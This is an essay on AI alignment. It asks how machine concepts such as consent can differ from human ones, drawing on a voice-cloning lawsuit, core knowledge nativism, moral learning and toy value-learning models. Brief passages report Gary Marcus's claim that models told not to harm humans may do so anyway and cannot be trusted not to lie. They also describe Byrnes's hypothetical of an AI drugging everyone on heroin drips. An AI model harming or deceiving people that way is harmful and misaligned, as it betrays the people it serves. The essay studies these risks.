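# Which differences between human and machine concepts matter for the alignment of learned values

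## Three ways a machine's concept can differ from a human one

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that act on the goals and values people mean them to have. Those values depend on concepts. To avoid harm or respect consent, a system has to tell harm from inconvenience and agreement from silence, and today's systems mostly learn these distinctions from examples. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and machines have to share concepts before they can share values. They use an example from child psychology, in which the same amount of juice is poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. A young child will believe that the tall glass holds more, even after watching the pouring. A child and an adult can therefore both want a fair split and still fail to agree on one, because only the adult has the concept of volume.

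A machine with an odd concept of consent could go wrong in much the same way. But a concept can be odd in several different ways, which are easier to tell apart using a single example.

### The voice recordings

An audiobook narrator has posted recordings of her voice publicly online. A company downloads them without asking her and uses them to train a voice model, a program that can read any text aloud in a voice like hers. Did she consent?

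A similar dispute is already in court. In May 2026, a group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and narrators filed nine class actions against Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and others, according to Meisel's *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (2026). One of the nine, Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) against the speech-synthesis company ElevenLabs, alleges that the company extracted voiceprints (mathematical signatures of a voice) from recordings the plaintiffs had made for journalistic, literary and artistic purposes. The lawyers argue that because the company didn't ask, the speakers lost the chance to decide what others did with their voices, which can't be replaced the way a stolen card number can. They also argue that the resulting products now compete with the speakers for work. A narrator costs $250 to $400 per finished hour, while one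 of ElevenLabs' plans costs $99 a month. These are allegations, and two of the defendants have asked judges to dismiss the claims, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

Older rules give no clean answer. In a suit against the voice company Lovo, which Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) describes, the court held that copyright protects a particular recording, and neither the voice in it nor new recordings that merely imitate it. The plaintiffs' claims under New York's right-of-publicity laws, which restrict the use of someone's voice for advertising or trade, went ahead all the same. Even a person who has agreed to something may dispute how far the agreement reaches. Nicholas Robinson argued that he had let Facebook and Messenger use his voice only so that he could communicate. According to Biometric Update's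 *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, the judge found that by accepting Meta's terms he had given permission broad enough to defeat his claim under a state anti-hacking law, although the terms never used the word "voiceprint". And in a case that the former radio host David Greene brought against Google, the judge acknowledged applying to generative AI a California statute written well before the technology existed, as Clubic's *Google devra répondre en justice aux accusations d’IA vocale d’un ex‑présentateur* reports. (Google says that it paid a professional actor for the voice in question.)

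A judge can find "permission" under an anti-hacking law without finding that anyone was treated well, since legal and moral questions differ. Still, people who have used the concept of consent all their lives are arguing about how to extend it to new cases.

### Three machines

Suppose that three machines have each learned to sort actions into those that a person consented to and those that the person did not.

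The odd-format machine gives the verdict a careful human would give in every case, including the narrator's. But no single part of it becomes active when someone agrees to something. Its concept of consent is spread across thousands of numbers, and no engineer can label any of them.

The public-is-permitted machine disagrees with people even on cases that hardly anyone finds puzzling. Suppose a shop copies a holiday photograph from a stranger's public web page and prints it in an advertisement. Most people would call this use without consent, but the machine classes it as consented because it treats whatever is public as permitted. This rule often gives the right answer, since people usually publish things so that others will read or hear them. A learner that meets mostly such cases can therefore do well while tracking publicness instead of permission. Rane and colleagues mention the same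 kind of mistake in an image classifier, which came to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures.

The lookalike machine would pass any test made up of familiar cases, such as the holiday photograph or the patient who signed a form without knowing what it was for. Voice copying is new to it, so it finds the familiar cases that most resemble voice copying on the surface: playing a public recording, saving it for the train, or quoting a line of it in a review. Those were all fine, so it classes training the voice model as fine too. The result doesn't depend on the narrator's say over what others do with her voice, which is a large part of what consent is meant to protect.

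This last machine's defect lies in how it gets from old cases to the new one, not in its verdict. People disagree about voice copying, and equally shallow matching could produce "no consent", say because downloading a recording looks a bit like photocopying a whole book. The lookalike machine and the public-is-permitted machine both class the narrator as having consented, so her case alone cannot separate them, and the holiday photograph is needed to tell them apart.

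### Concepts, representations and formats

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out the main views. A concept might be a mental representation, something in the mind that stands for cats or for consent. It might be an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about cats. Or it might be an abstract object, roughly the meaning of a word, which many thinkers can grasp. To compare people with machines, it is enough to define a concept more loosely as whatever a person or system uses to group cases together and draw inferences about them.

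The philosophers' disagreement does bear on whether the odd-format machine has *our* concept of consent. If concepts are abilities, it plainly does. Christopher Peacocke, who takes concepts to be abstract objects, holds that the same concept can have different mental representations in different individuals, so on his view an unfamiliar encoding doesn't rule out a shared concept either. Only those who identify the concept with the representation itself have reason to doubt that the machine shares ours. They can reply that two minds may hold separate instances of one type of representation, much as two speakers can each utter the word "chair". But the machine's representation can belong to the same type as ours only if the type is broad enough to include encodings that have very little in common.

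A representation is a part of a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) separates its content (what it is about) from its vehicle (what carries the content, such as a pattern of activity in a group of neurons). Questions about format concern which computations a given kind of vehicle makes possible. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) extend this to the layers of artificial neural networks. They define a format by the constraints that determine which transformations a vehicle can undergo, and add that different vehicles can often carry the same content.

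In their best example, female baboons keep track of a two-level ranking, of families within the troop and of individuals within each family. A baboon could store the same ranks in something like a long list of sentences (X outranks Y, X outranks Z, and so on) or something like a family tree. But when one animal rises, a single change to the tree updates all her relations, while the list needs a separate correction for each. Partly for this reason, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp proposed that baboons use something like the tree. For the odd-format machine, "internal format" includes both vehicle and format, meaning how a system encodes a concept, as distinct from which cases the concept covers.

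### Boundaries and values

A concept's category boundary separates the cases it covers from those it does not. According to the classical theory of concepts, which has faced serious objections in psychology and philosophy for decades, a definition sets this boundary. For example, something is a bachelor if and only if it is unmarried and a man, so one can classify a new case by checking each condition. If consent had a definition of that kind that everybody accepted, the narrator's case could be settled the same way. But the people in the courtroom disputes over voices do not seem to be checking agreed conditions.

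The public-is-permitted machine may have a faulty concept of consent, or it may have an accurate concept of something else, "agreed to or public", that we have mislabeled as consent, so it is unclear in what sense its boundary is in the wrong place. Martínez describes the general problem. If a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp both produce the same inner state, a crude causal theory makes that state mean "red, or white and lit red", and then it can never be mistaken. The most popular solution appeals to the state's function. A representation is in error when it fails to perform its function, as a heart does when it stops pumping. Theorists developed this account for biological functions, and applying it to trained networks takes a further step. That step seems reasonable enough for a machine that developers trained to recognize consent. Its answer on the holiday photograph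 then counts as an error about consent rather than a truth about some other category.

Consent is also a value-laden concept, unlike the concept of a wolf, because applying it correctly depends partly on what people value. Whether posting a recording counts as agreeing to a voice model depends partly on how much weight people give to a speaker's control over her voice and how much they give to everyone's freedom to use what is public, so measuring the recording more closely will not settle the question.

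### Where the familiar cases come from

Language models, the systems behind current chatbots, get their stock of cases in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, and so learns a good deal about how people use words such as "consent". In fine-tuning, developers shape the network's behaviour by training it further on a much smaller set of examples or human ratings. Rane and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the ratings act on behaviour, and that nobody knew exactly how the resulting changes affect a model's concepts.

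A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later. Such shifts often coincide with cases that are new to people, but either can occur without the other. If a model's training text ends before voice cloning became common, the narrator's case involves a shift for that model, even if everyone around it made up their minds about such cases long ago. A model trained on the filings from Chicago faces no such shift, although the people who wrote them still disagree.

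### How the differences are related

Internal format, the boundary across familiar cases and the extension to new cases are not independent. Extension to new cases, meaning how a system applies a concept to a kind of situation that earlier examples did not settle, is the part of the boundary that those examples leave open. The faults of the public-is-permitted machine and the lookalike machine therefore overlap, and a single bad rule can produce both. A machine that equates public with permitted will go wrong on the photograph and also on cases that the next technology creates. Which cases count as familiar also changes over time. If courts and custom settle the narrator's case, voice copying will become a familiar case, and a lookalike machine that nobody has retrained will then have an ordinary boundary error.

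W. V. O. Quine's story about translation, which Rane and colleagues retell, helps show what is special about the open part. A linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "temporal stage of a rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine argued that no behaviour the linguist could observe would decide between them. The lookalike machine's rule agrees with the human one on all the evidence so far, but the two give different verdicts as soon as someone trains a voice model. Quine's rival translations are closer to the odd-format machine, because an outsider who watched only its verdicts would never detect a difference.

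Format may cause trouble on familiar cases, on new ones, or nowhere. For example, a computer that stores numbers in binary gets the same answers to everyday whole-number sums as a schoolchild working in decimal. But many programs add 0.1 and 0.2 and print an answer with a stray digit far to the right, because binary has no exact finite form for a tenth. The odd-format machine avoids such errors only because we stipulated that it does. With a real network, somebody would have to find out whether the format affects its answers, and on which cases.

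### What "alien" leaves unsaid

Writers on AI often ask whether machines will have "alien" concepts, and the word can refer to any of these differences. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* mostly uses it for concepts that are hard for us to interpret or that have no counterpart in our own thinking, such as a physics far beyond ours. It also considers whether a system that already picks out the same things as a human concept will represent them in stranger ways as it improves. The philosopher Carlsmith uses the word differently in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, where he warns that a claim of alienness depends on the level of description. He thinks one should look at the behaviour of the whole system, and that strange circuits alone are not enough to make it alien. He writes that being human-like effectively consists in successfully carrying good behaviour over to new inputs.

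The odd-format machine is thoroughly alien by the standard of strange representations but fully human by Carlsmith's. The lookalike machine fails Carlsmith's standard, even though its insides might be quite easy to read. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it is alien. The same ambiguity affects a prediction that people have drawn from core knowledge nativism (the view that humans are born with a few systems of knowledge on which later concepts build), that networks without this inheritance will learn alien concepts. Until someone specifies whether the prediction is about format, familiar cases or new ones, it is not clear what would test it.

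What a system understands is also separate from what it pursues. A machine could understand consent correctly and still copy the narrator's voice, because nothing in its goals counts against it. The lawyers at Loevy & Loevy accuse ElevenLabs of a human version of this. The company seeks approval before it uses the voices of Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey, so it knows how to ask, but the lawyers allege that it chose not to ask working narrators. A system's goals do still depend on its concepts. A machine that maximizes paperclips must have paperclips in its model of the world, as *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out, because a goal has to be stated in terms of what the system can represent. Similarly, a machine that aims to respect consent aims at its own concept of consent, with the boundary wherever training happened to leave it.

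## Core knowledge nativism and what it predicts about learned values

Philosophers and psychologists have argued for centuries over how much of human knowledge comes from experience. Empiricists hold that babies start with their senses and a general ability to learn, while nativists hold that they also start with some knowledge of the world. Core knowledge nativism limits this innate knowledge to a few systems. Its best-known proponent is the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke.

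Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, argue that later skills and beliefs build on four separate systems, which represent inanimate objects, agents and their goals, approximate number, and the geometry of the surrounding space. They also suggest a fifth, for telling possible members of one's own group from outsiders. They reject the idea that the mind is a single learning system that finds regularities in whatever it experiences, which they trace from Locke and Hume to modern neural network researchers. They also reject the idea that it is a large collection of special-purpose devices, each of which evolved for one job.

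Each system has a few principles and some characteristic limits. Infants expect an object to move as one connected whole, to travel along an unbroken path, and to affect other objects only by touching them. Infants can track only about three objects at a time, adults following moving objects on a screen can track three or four, and monkeys show a similar limit. Spelke and Kinzler take these similar limits as evidence that one ancient system persists throughout life.

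By the time of *What Babies Know* (2022), Spelke counted at least six systems of core knowledge. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) lists them as places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. In one experiment she relies on for agents, three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier to an object, which lit up when the hand touched it. Once the infants had grown bored, the experimenters removed the barrier. The infants looked longer if the hand still took the roundabout path, as if they had expected it to go straight to its goal. When the object lit up without being touched, the effect disappeared. Babies of this age cannot yet reach for things, but they already seem to connect causing a change with having a goal and pursuing it efficiently.

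Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, calls a system innate if it already works at the infant's first informative encounters with the things it applies to. Critics such as Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that she treats core knowledge as simply the product of evolution and so leaves its development unexplained. This dispute matters more for psychology than for AI, because a network that starts from random numbers has no core knowledge at first, and its values depend on what it has acquired by the end of training.

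### From core knowledge to alien values

Spelke's theory can serve as the starting point of an argument that AI systems will learn alien values:

1. Human concepts rest on a few innate systems of knowledge.
2. Neural networks lack those systems.
3. Networks therefore form different abstractions from the ones people form.
4. Concepts of value, such as harm and consent, build on whatever abstractions a learner has.
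5. The values a network learns will therefore fail in new situations, even if they look right in familiar ones.

Nativists have asserted only parts of this argument in print. Premise 1 is Spelke's thesis. Some AI researchers defend premise 2 and have tried to test it. Spelke and Kinzler offer some support for premise 4 in humans, citing evidence that representations of goal-directed action guide adults' moral intuitions. Applying premise 4 to networks is a reconstruction, as are steps 3 and 5.

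The audiobook narrator's case shows why someone might find the argument persuasive. Judging whether she consented to the voice model requires seeing her as an agent who posted her recordings for a purpose, and distinguishing that purpose from what the company did afterwards. A learner with no grasp of agents and purposes would have to sort the cases by something else, such as whether a recording was public.

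The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes close to asserting the conclusion, but for a different reason. In December 2025, he said that nobody can really align large language models. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he complained that models told not to harm humans "do anyway, or at least potentially do anyway". He blamed their lack of world models (internal models of how things in the world behave), and the remarks Axios reported did not mention innate knowledge. His complaint also doesn't show that the models have an odd concept of harm, since a model might identify an action as harmful and still take it.

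Marcus gave a more detailed diagnosis in an interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*. In the 1990s he trained small networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Because even numbers in binary always end in 0, the training examples fit the rule "copy every digit except the last, and write 0 there" as well as they fit "copy every digit". Marcus concludes that networks approximate the list of cases a concept covers without getting its abstract meaning, and he thinks today's much larger models still break down far from their training data. He also says they can't be relied on to obey the instruction "Don't lie". The binary example clearly shows a learner doing well on familiar cases and extending the rule wrongly. But those networks had a single hidden layer,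 so it is weak evidence of how often current models make the same kind of mistake.

### Do networks lack core knowledge?

The largest direct test of premise 2 is a benchmark called CoreCognition. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions about images and videos, covering twelve abilities. In one type of question, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The researchers tested 230 models with 11 different prompts each. People averaged 87.0%, and the best model in their main comparison, OpenAI's o1, averaged 74.9%. (The text of the paper gives a gap of 15.91 points, which is larger than the 12 points between those two averages.) The averages hide large differences between abilities:

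| Ability | People | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | 88.1% | 57.0% |
| Seeing what others see | 92.0% | 55.2% |
| Seeing what others want | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Using tools to reach goals | 91.9% | 98.2% |

Models tended to do worst on abilities that children develop early. Most of these abilities also improved less with model size than later-developing ones did, and larger models were worse at working out what others see.

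Li and colleagues tested whether models' right answers came from understanding by altering the image or video in 45 questions so that the same question had the opposite answer. A model that understands the concept should get both versions right, while one that relies on a familiar-looking scene should get only the original right. Most models beat chance on both versions, but unlike people, almost none did equally well on both. Some of the strongest, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions.

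These results suggest that many models relied on shortcuts, but they are weaker evidence that the models lacked core knowledge in Spelke's sense. Li and colleagues took their twelve abilities from Jean Piaget's stages of child development, and they describe infants as developing object permanence through sensory and physical interaction, which is not a nativist account. They also place understanding of intentions in Piaget's last stage, although Spelke finds a grasp of goals at three months. o1 outscored people on understanding intentions, which is probably the ability in the table that matters most for consent. Other models had quite different strengths and weaknesses. QVQ-72B-Preview, for example, scored 83.3% on seeing what others see but only 30.7% on seeing what others want. If a shared lack of innate knowledge explained the failures, one would expect the models to have more similar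 weaknesses.

When the prompt included a short description of the concept being tested, accuracy rose by more than 6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the models do have some core knowledge scattered across their parameters but have trouble retrieving it. The scores are also out of date, since all the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier and are several generations old as of October 2026. The finding about size would be more worrying if it held for newer systems, because it implies that making models larger won't close the gap on its own.

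Even if networks do begin without anything like core knowledge, step 3 doesn't follow. Spelke and Kinzler, who are nativists, say that core principles help children because they are true, at least at the scale of everyday life. Solid objects, for example, really do move along unbroken paths. A network with enough data might therefore discover such principles for itself, in which case they would be natural abstractions (concepts that many different learners reach because the structure of the world favours them). Spelke contrasts infants with machines that play chess and Go to argue that infants learn flexibly from far less information. This leaves open whether a machine with far more information could end up with the same concepts. It would need the right information, though, since Marcus's networks could not have learned what to do with the last digit from even numbers alone, however many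 they were given.

### The reply from human text

Language models also have an advantage over a learner that gets its data from a camera, because the people who wrote the models' training text had already used human concepts to divide up the world. If a model can predict how people use the word "consent" across millions of documents, it seems that it must have learned a good part of the concept.

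Spelke's theory supports this reply more than one might expect. She thinks that humans share their core systems with many other animals, perhaps even fish, and that language sets humans apart by letting children combine core concepts into new ones. Language also guides children to the concepts people in their culture find useful. Useful concepts tend to get short, frequent words, so a child can learn a lot from which words people use and when. Spelke describes a child's native language as a "treasure trove of information about the culture". Language models have access to the same clues, and to far more of them than any child hears.

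A nativist can answer that the clues only help a learner who already has the underlying concepts. Spelke calls language a source of cultural information for children "who are equipped with core knowledge", though she wasn't discussing AI. On this view, hearing "consent" helps a child pick out one of the many combinations of concepts she can already form. A network without the concepts of agents and goals would have nothing to combine. Spelke's book also gives a reason to think that text can't supply these concepts, because she argues there that people never put core knowledge into words, partly because everyone already has it. For example, few authors explain that a ball still exists after someone puts a cup over it.

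What networks most need to learn might be what people are least likely to write down. But language carries traces of core knowledge. Spelke points out that "in" and "on" mark physical relations that infants' object system already represents. In her 2024 response, she also accepts evidence from Lin and Dillon that ordinary words activate core knowledge. When the experimenters described two joined line segments as an incomplete object, people closed the shape, and when they described the same segments as an incomplete path, people extended the line. Those people already had core knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network could reconstruct it from words alone. The model o1 did well on what others want and badly on hidden objects, which would fit the idea that models learn what people write about. But QVQ's scores don't fit it, and poor vision could explain some of the failures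 on images.

The reply that appeals to human text seems fairly strong for harm, honesty and consent. People argue about these concepts constantly in novels, court judgments and advice columns, and they spell out many assumptions of the kind they leave unstated when they write about cups and balls. The reply is weakest on cases nobody has written about yet.

### Is any moral knowledge innate?

Some nativists hold that people are also born with moral knowledge. The legal scholar John Mikhail argues for a universal moral grammar, modelled on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. Most people think that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but may not push a man in front of the trolley to stop it. Few can state a principle that explains both judgments. Mikhail infers that people unconsciously analyse actions into means, ends and side effects, and apply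 rules that children could not have worked out from the little moral instruction they receive. If he is right, networks start without the moral knowledge that people are born with, and the argument for alien values no longer has to rely on claims about concepts of objects and agents.

The best-known evidence from infants is a 2007 study by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom. Infants aged six and ten months watched a character fail to climb a hill, then saw one character push it up and another push it down. Most of the infants then reached for the helper. The ManyBabies consortium, a network of infant researchers, later repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories with more than 500 infants. About half chose the helper, as expected by chance. This makes the original finding a poor foundation for a theory of innate morality, though it doesn't prove that infants are indifferent to helping.

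Spelke had her own doubts about such studies. In the *Précis*, she notes that babies look at and touch things because they are curious about them, so an infant might reach for the helper because it ended a tedious run of failures and let something new happen. Spelke later added that moral judgment depends on intentions, which are hard to read from the action. Pushing someone up a hill is praiseworthy if the aim is to help them climb, but not if it is to get them out of the way. Core knowledge builds on perception, so it can't readily distinguish the two. She concludes that moral evaluation probably emerges through learning. Hamlin (2023) disagrees in *Core morality?*, arguing that young infants do understand social goals and intentions.

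The leading defender of core knowledge doesn't think babies are born with a morality. Anyone who uses her theory to predict that machines will learn alien values therefore has to argue that children learn their values using core concepts, and that a learner without those concepts would learn different values from the same lessons.

### Learning a rule from three examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have proposed a way for children to learn moral rules without any innate ones. It relies on the size principle, from Bayesian theories of how people learn concepts. When several rules fit the examples, the learner should favour the one that covers the fewest cases, and favour it more strongly with each new example.

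Suppose a toy can end up broken in twelve ways. In four of them a child breaks it herself, and in the other eight she merely fails to prevent it. An adult scolds her three times, always for breaking a toy herself. These examples fit a narrow rule, "don't break toys", which covers 4 cases. They also fit a wide one, "don't let toys get broken", which covers all 12. If each scolding is a random draw from the cases that the adult's rule forbids, any particular case has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the wide one. For three independent scoldings, the probabilities are (1/4)³ = 1/64 and (1/12)³ = 1/1,728. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by

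(12/4)³ = 27 to 1.

A child who began with no preference between the rules should now be about 96% confident in the narrow one. Even if she first thought the wide rule nine times as likely, she should end up favouring the narrow rule by 3 to 1. This is because, if the adult objected to all twelve, it would be an odd coincidence for every scolding to fall among the same four. Nichols and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why people come to treat doing harm as different from allowing it.

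The calculation depends on how the examples reach the learner. Suppose someone picks three cases for unrelated reasons, the child happens to break a toy in each, and he labels all three "forbidden". Both rules predict those labels with certainty, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the learner has no reason to prefer the narrow rule. A single case of failing to prevent a breakage, labelled "allowed", would rule out the broad rule. A developer who trains a network on labelled cases therefore can't rely on the size principle to choose between rules that fit the labels equally well.

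The calculation also depends on which rules the learner can consider, which in turn depends on core knowledge. To distinguish breaking a toy from letting it break, a child needs some idea of an agent who causes things to happen. A learner without this idea might still notice noise. Six of the twelve breakages are loud: the child's own four and two that she failed to prevent. For this learner, the three scoldings favour "no loud breakages" over the wide rule by (12/6)³ = 8 to 1. It reasons as well as the child does, but it will blame her for the two loud breakages that she only failed to prevent.

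Nichols's account is therefore a rival to moral nativism but compatible with core knowledge nativism. It also gives the argument for alien values its most plausible mechanism, since two learners with different candidate rules can draw different boundaries from the same examples. But the mechanism requires that networks lack the relevant distinction, which researchers can check by giving language models pairs of moral cases that differ only in whether someone did the harm or allowed it.

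### Innate drives

People may also be born with drives, which, unlike concepts, make some outcomes rewarding and others unpleasant. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks which human drives programmers might imitate if someone built an AI that learned the way he thinks the brain does. He compares innate drives to a reward function, the part of a learning system that scores what happens so the system learns to seek higher scores. He focuses on two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that people we like or admire approve of us, and Byrnes believes this drive is why people feel pride and internalize social norms.

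A system could have a perfectly human concept of suffering without any drive to prevent it. Even a system with that drive could do harm. Byrnes worries that a powerful AI with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. This could happen even if the AI understood pleasure correctly, because it wouldn't care about other things that people care about, such as respecting someone's wish to live a normal life. Nativism about concepts doesn't predict this failure, and better concepts wouldn't prevent it.

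Drives need something to trigger them. Byrnes thinks that people innately detect other people through faces, gait, speech sounds and soft touch. These cues reliably produce sympathy for family members and not for bacteria, while people disagree about flies. An AI could draw the scope of sympathy too narrowly and be indifferent to humans, or too broadly and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes warns that this scope is only partly a matter of generalization. What people want also affects whom they sympathize with, since they sometimes shut out another person's suffering because doing so feels better.

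Copying the human inheritance would not guarantee good values either. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights. Spelke and Kinzler have a similar concern about the possible core system for social groups. A readiness to divide people into "us" and "them" may once have helped humans find trustworthy partners, but they think it may now contribute to intolerance and war. A network without this system might be safer, though it would be less human in that respect.

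### Boundaries, new cases and format

Core knowledge nativism is mainly a theory about which properties a learner uses to group things and draw inferences. If networks lack core knowledge and never acquire a substitute, we would expect them to draw category boundaries in different places than people do, as the learner that went by noise did. Training can correct many of these differences on familiar cases, because human text and ratings contain the right answers, so the prediction is strongest for new cases. A network might learn from thousands of documents that the shop shouldn't have used the holiday photograph and still treat the narrator's recordings like any other public file.

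The theory settles much less about internal format, and nativists disagree about it even for humans. The psychologist Susan Carey holds that core representations are image-like, whereas Spelke thinks they combine image-like and language-like elements. Yet both accept that infants have core knowledge of objects and number. Since nativists can agree on what infants know while disagreeing about how infants encode it, an unfamiliar encoding in a network can't by itself confirm the prediction of alien concepts. However, Li and colleagues suspect that models struggle to use basic knowledge because it is spread so thinly across their parameters. If so, the encoding would affect the models' answers.

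## Internal format: when a different encoding changes what is learned

One argument holds that internal format can be ignored. An AI system does harm by acting, and its actions depend on its goals and on its verdicts about particular cases, such as whether a narrator consented or whether a remark would mislead someone. Two systems with the same goals and the same verdict in every possible case will act alike, so neither can be more dangerous than the other. On this view, the odd-format machine's encoding makes no difference to its safety. People already trust each other without knowing how their brains encode concepts, as parents do when they hire a babysitter.

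The argument is valid, and it is a good reason not to panic about strange circuits. But it requires two systems to agree in every possible case, which nobody can check. Developers compare systems on a finite set of cases, and two systems that agree on all of them may still disagree on the next one. The argument also leaves out later learning. Many systems continue to learn from fine-tuning or users' feedback, and two that agree about everything now may learn different things from the same new data. Both problems appear in an example small enough to work out by hand.

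### A diary, a novel and a voice

Gaussian process regression is a standard statistical method that predicts a number for a new case from the numbers for old ones, assuming that similar cases have similar numbers. It requires a similarity for every pair of cases, which here will be 1 for a case and itself and 0 for two unrelated cases.

Suppose that two learners use this method to score ways of treating a friend, with negative scores for wrong actions and positive scores for acceptable ones. A teacher gives both of them the same two lessons. Reading the friend's diary unasked scores −1, and reading the friend's published novel scores +1. Both learners put the similarity between these cases at 0.2, since both involve reading something the friend wrote. To score a new case, a learner multiplies its similarity to each old case by a weight and adds the results. The weights have to give the right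 scores for the two lessons, so

(diary weight) + 0.2 × (novel weight) = −1

0.2 × (diary weight) + (novel weight) = +1

The only solution is −1.25 for the diary and +1.25 for the novel.

Now the learners meet a new case, copying the friend's voice from public recordings. One learner gives it a similarity of 0.8 to the diary and 0.3 to the novel, perhaps because copying a voice and reading a diary both take something personal without asking. The other learner has the two numbers the other way round, perhaps because the recordings and the novel are both public. Their predictions are

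−1.25 × 0.8 + 1.25 × 0.3 = −0.625

−1.25 × 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.8 = +0.625

One learner condemns the copying and the other approves of it, although both fit their lessons exactly. Testing them again on the diary and the novel would not reveal this disagreement. Their uncertainty wouldn't reveal it either, because the method gives both predictions the same margin of error (a standard deviation of about 0.58). Before the lessons, both learners would have predicted 0 for every case, as the usual version of the method does without data. They came to disagree only after learning from the same two lessons.

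The learner that relies on publicness is a small version of the lookalike machine. We can't determine mathematically which learner is right, because that depends on which similarities matter morally.

### What a rotation leaves alone

The two learners differ in similarity structure, meaning which cases a system treats as close to one another. Similarity structure is internal to a system, but it is distinct from internal format, because an encoding can change completely while every similarity stays the same.

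Networks represent a case as a list of numbers, or feature vector. A common way to measure the similarity of two cases is to multiply their lists entry by entry and add up the products. If the diary is (1, 0) and the novel is (0.2, 0.98), their similarity is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.98 = 0.2, as before. Rotating every vector by a quarter turn changes the diary to (0, 1) and the novel to (−0.98, 0.2), but their similarity is still 0 × (−0.98) + 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Since Gaussian process regression uses the vectors only to compute similarities, its predictions stay the same too, for the voice recordings or for anything else. The rotation would matter only to an engineer who had worked out that the first number stood for privacy, because it no longer does.

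Stretching an encoding, by contrast, can change what a system learns. Suppose a network has one number for how personal something is and another for how public it is. Multiplying the second number by ten in every case destroys no information, since dividing by ten would undo it. But it makes public things look far more alike, so a learner would generalize much more readily from one public thing to another. Two systems can therefore hold exactly the same information about a case and still learn different values from the same examples.

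Internal format, in the strict sense, is whatever can change in a representation while the similarities stay the same, as in a rotation. The argument for ignoring format is much more persuasive for rotations than for stretches. Researchers who compare people with machines rely on the same distinction. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which two systems' internal representations agree. Researchers can measure it by showing both systems the same cases and comparing the similarities between cases in each system. This can reveal agreement between systems that look quite different at a lower level of detail.

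Strict format can still affect learning in some machines. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by testing one number at a time. If one of the numbers records whether anyone gave permission, the tree needs only one test to find it. After a rotation, the same information is spread across several numbers, and the tree may need many tests or may learn some other rule that fits the training examples. Most neural networks also treat numbers separately at certain steps, such as when they set every negative number to zero, so a rotation in the middle of a network can matter unless the later layers change to match. As with the baboons' family tree, the format affects which computations are easy. But it affects only learners that are sensitive to the individual numbers, whereas a change in similarities affects any learner that reasons from similar cases.

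### Similarity and the learning of values

If similarities guide learning, a machine whose similarity judgments are less like people's should be worse at learning human values. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), first with algebra and then with data from people.

In the algebra, a teacher and a student each have a table of similarities between cases, and the student learns by Gaussian process regression. The student's error is the gap between its predictions and the ones it would have made with the teacher's table. Let ρ be the correlation between the two tables, and let σ be the spread of the entries, which Wynn and colleagues assume is the same in both. The difference between matching entries then has a standard deviation of

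σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

This is zero when the tables agree perfectly, about 0.45σ at a correlation of 0.9, σ at 0.5 and 1.4σ at 0. The similarities therefore diverge quickly at first as the correlation falls from 1, then more slowly.

The effect depends on which similarities are wrong. In the diary example, raising the similarity between the voice copying and the diary from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the prediction from −0.625 to −0.75. Raising the similarity between the diary and the novel by the same amount, from 0.2 to 0.3, moves it only to about −0.71. Wynn and colleagues derive the same pattern for larger numbers of cases. The error grows as either kind of similarity departs from the teacher's, but mistakes about how new cases relate to old ones increase it more than mistakes about how the old ones relate to each other.

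The derivation relies on the strong assumption that a new case is equally similar to every old one. This excludes the mistake that divided the two learners, who disagreed about *which* old case the voice copying resembled. With lessons of −1 and +1, the simplified formula gives a prediction of 0 however similar the new case is to the old ones. The derivation also measures distance from a learner with human similarities, which may differ from distance from the right answer.

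Wynn and colleagues ran simulations that don't rely on the simplification. They gave 50 imaginary actions moral scores from −3 to 3, computed the similarities between actions from those scores, and then corrupted the similarities to varying degrees. In more than 2,300 experiments with three kinds of learner, the learners took fewer immoral actions when the similarities were more accurate, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.80. When the similarities were corrupted enough, learners that used them did worse than a method that ignores similarity and learns about each action separately.

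### Fifty actions and ten values

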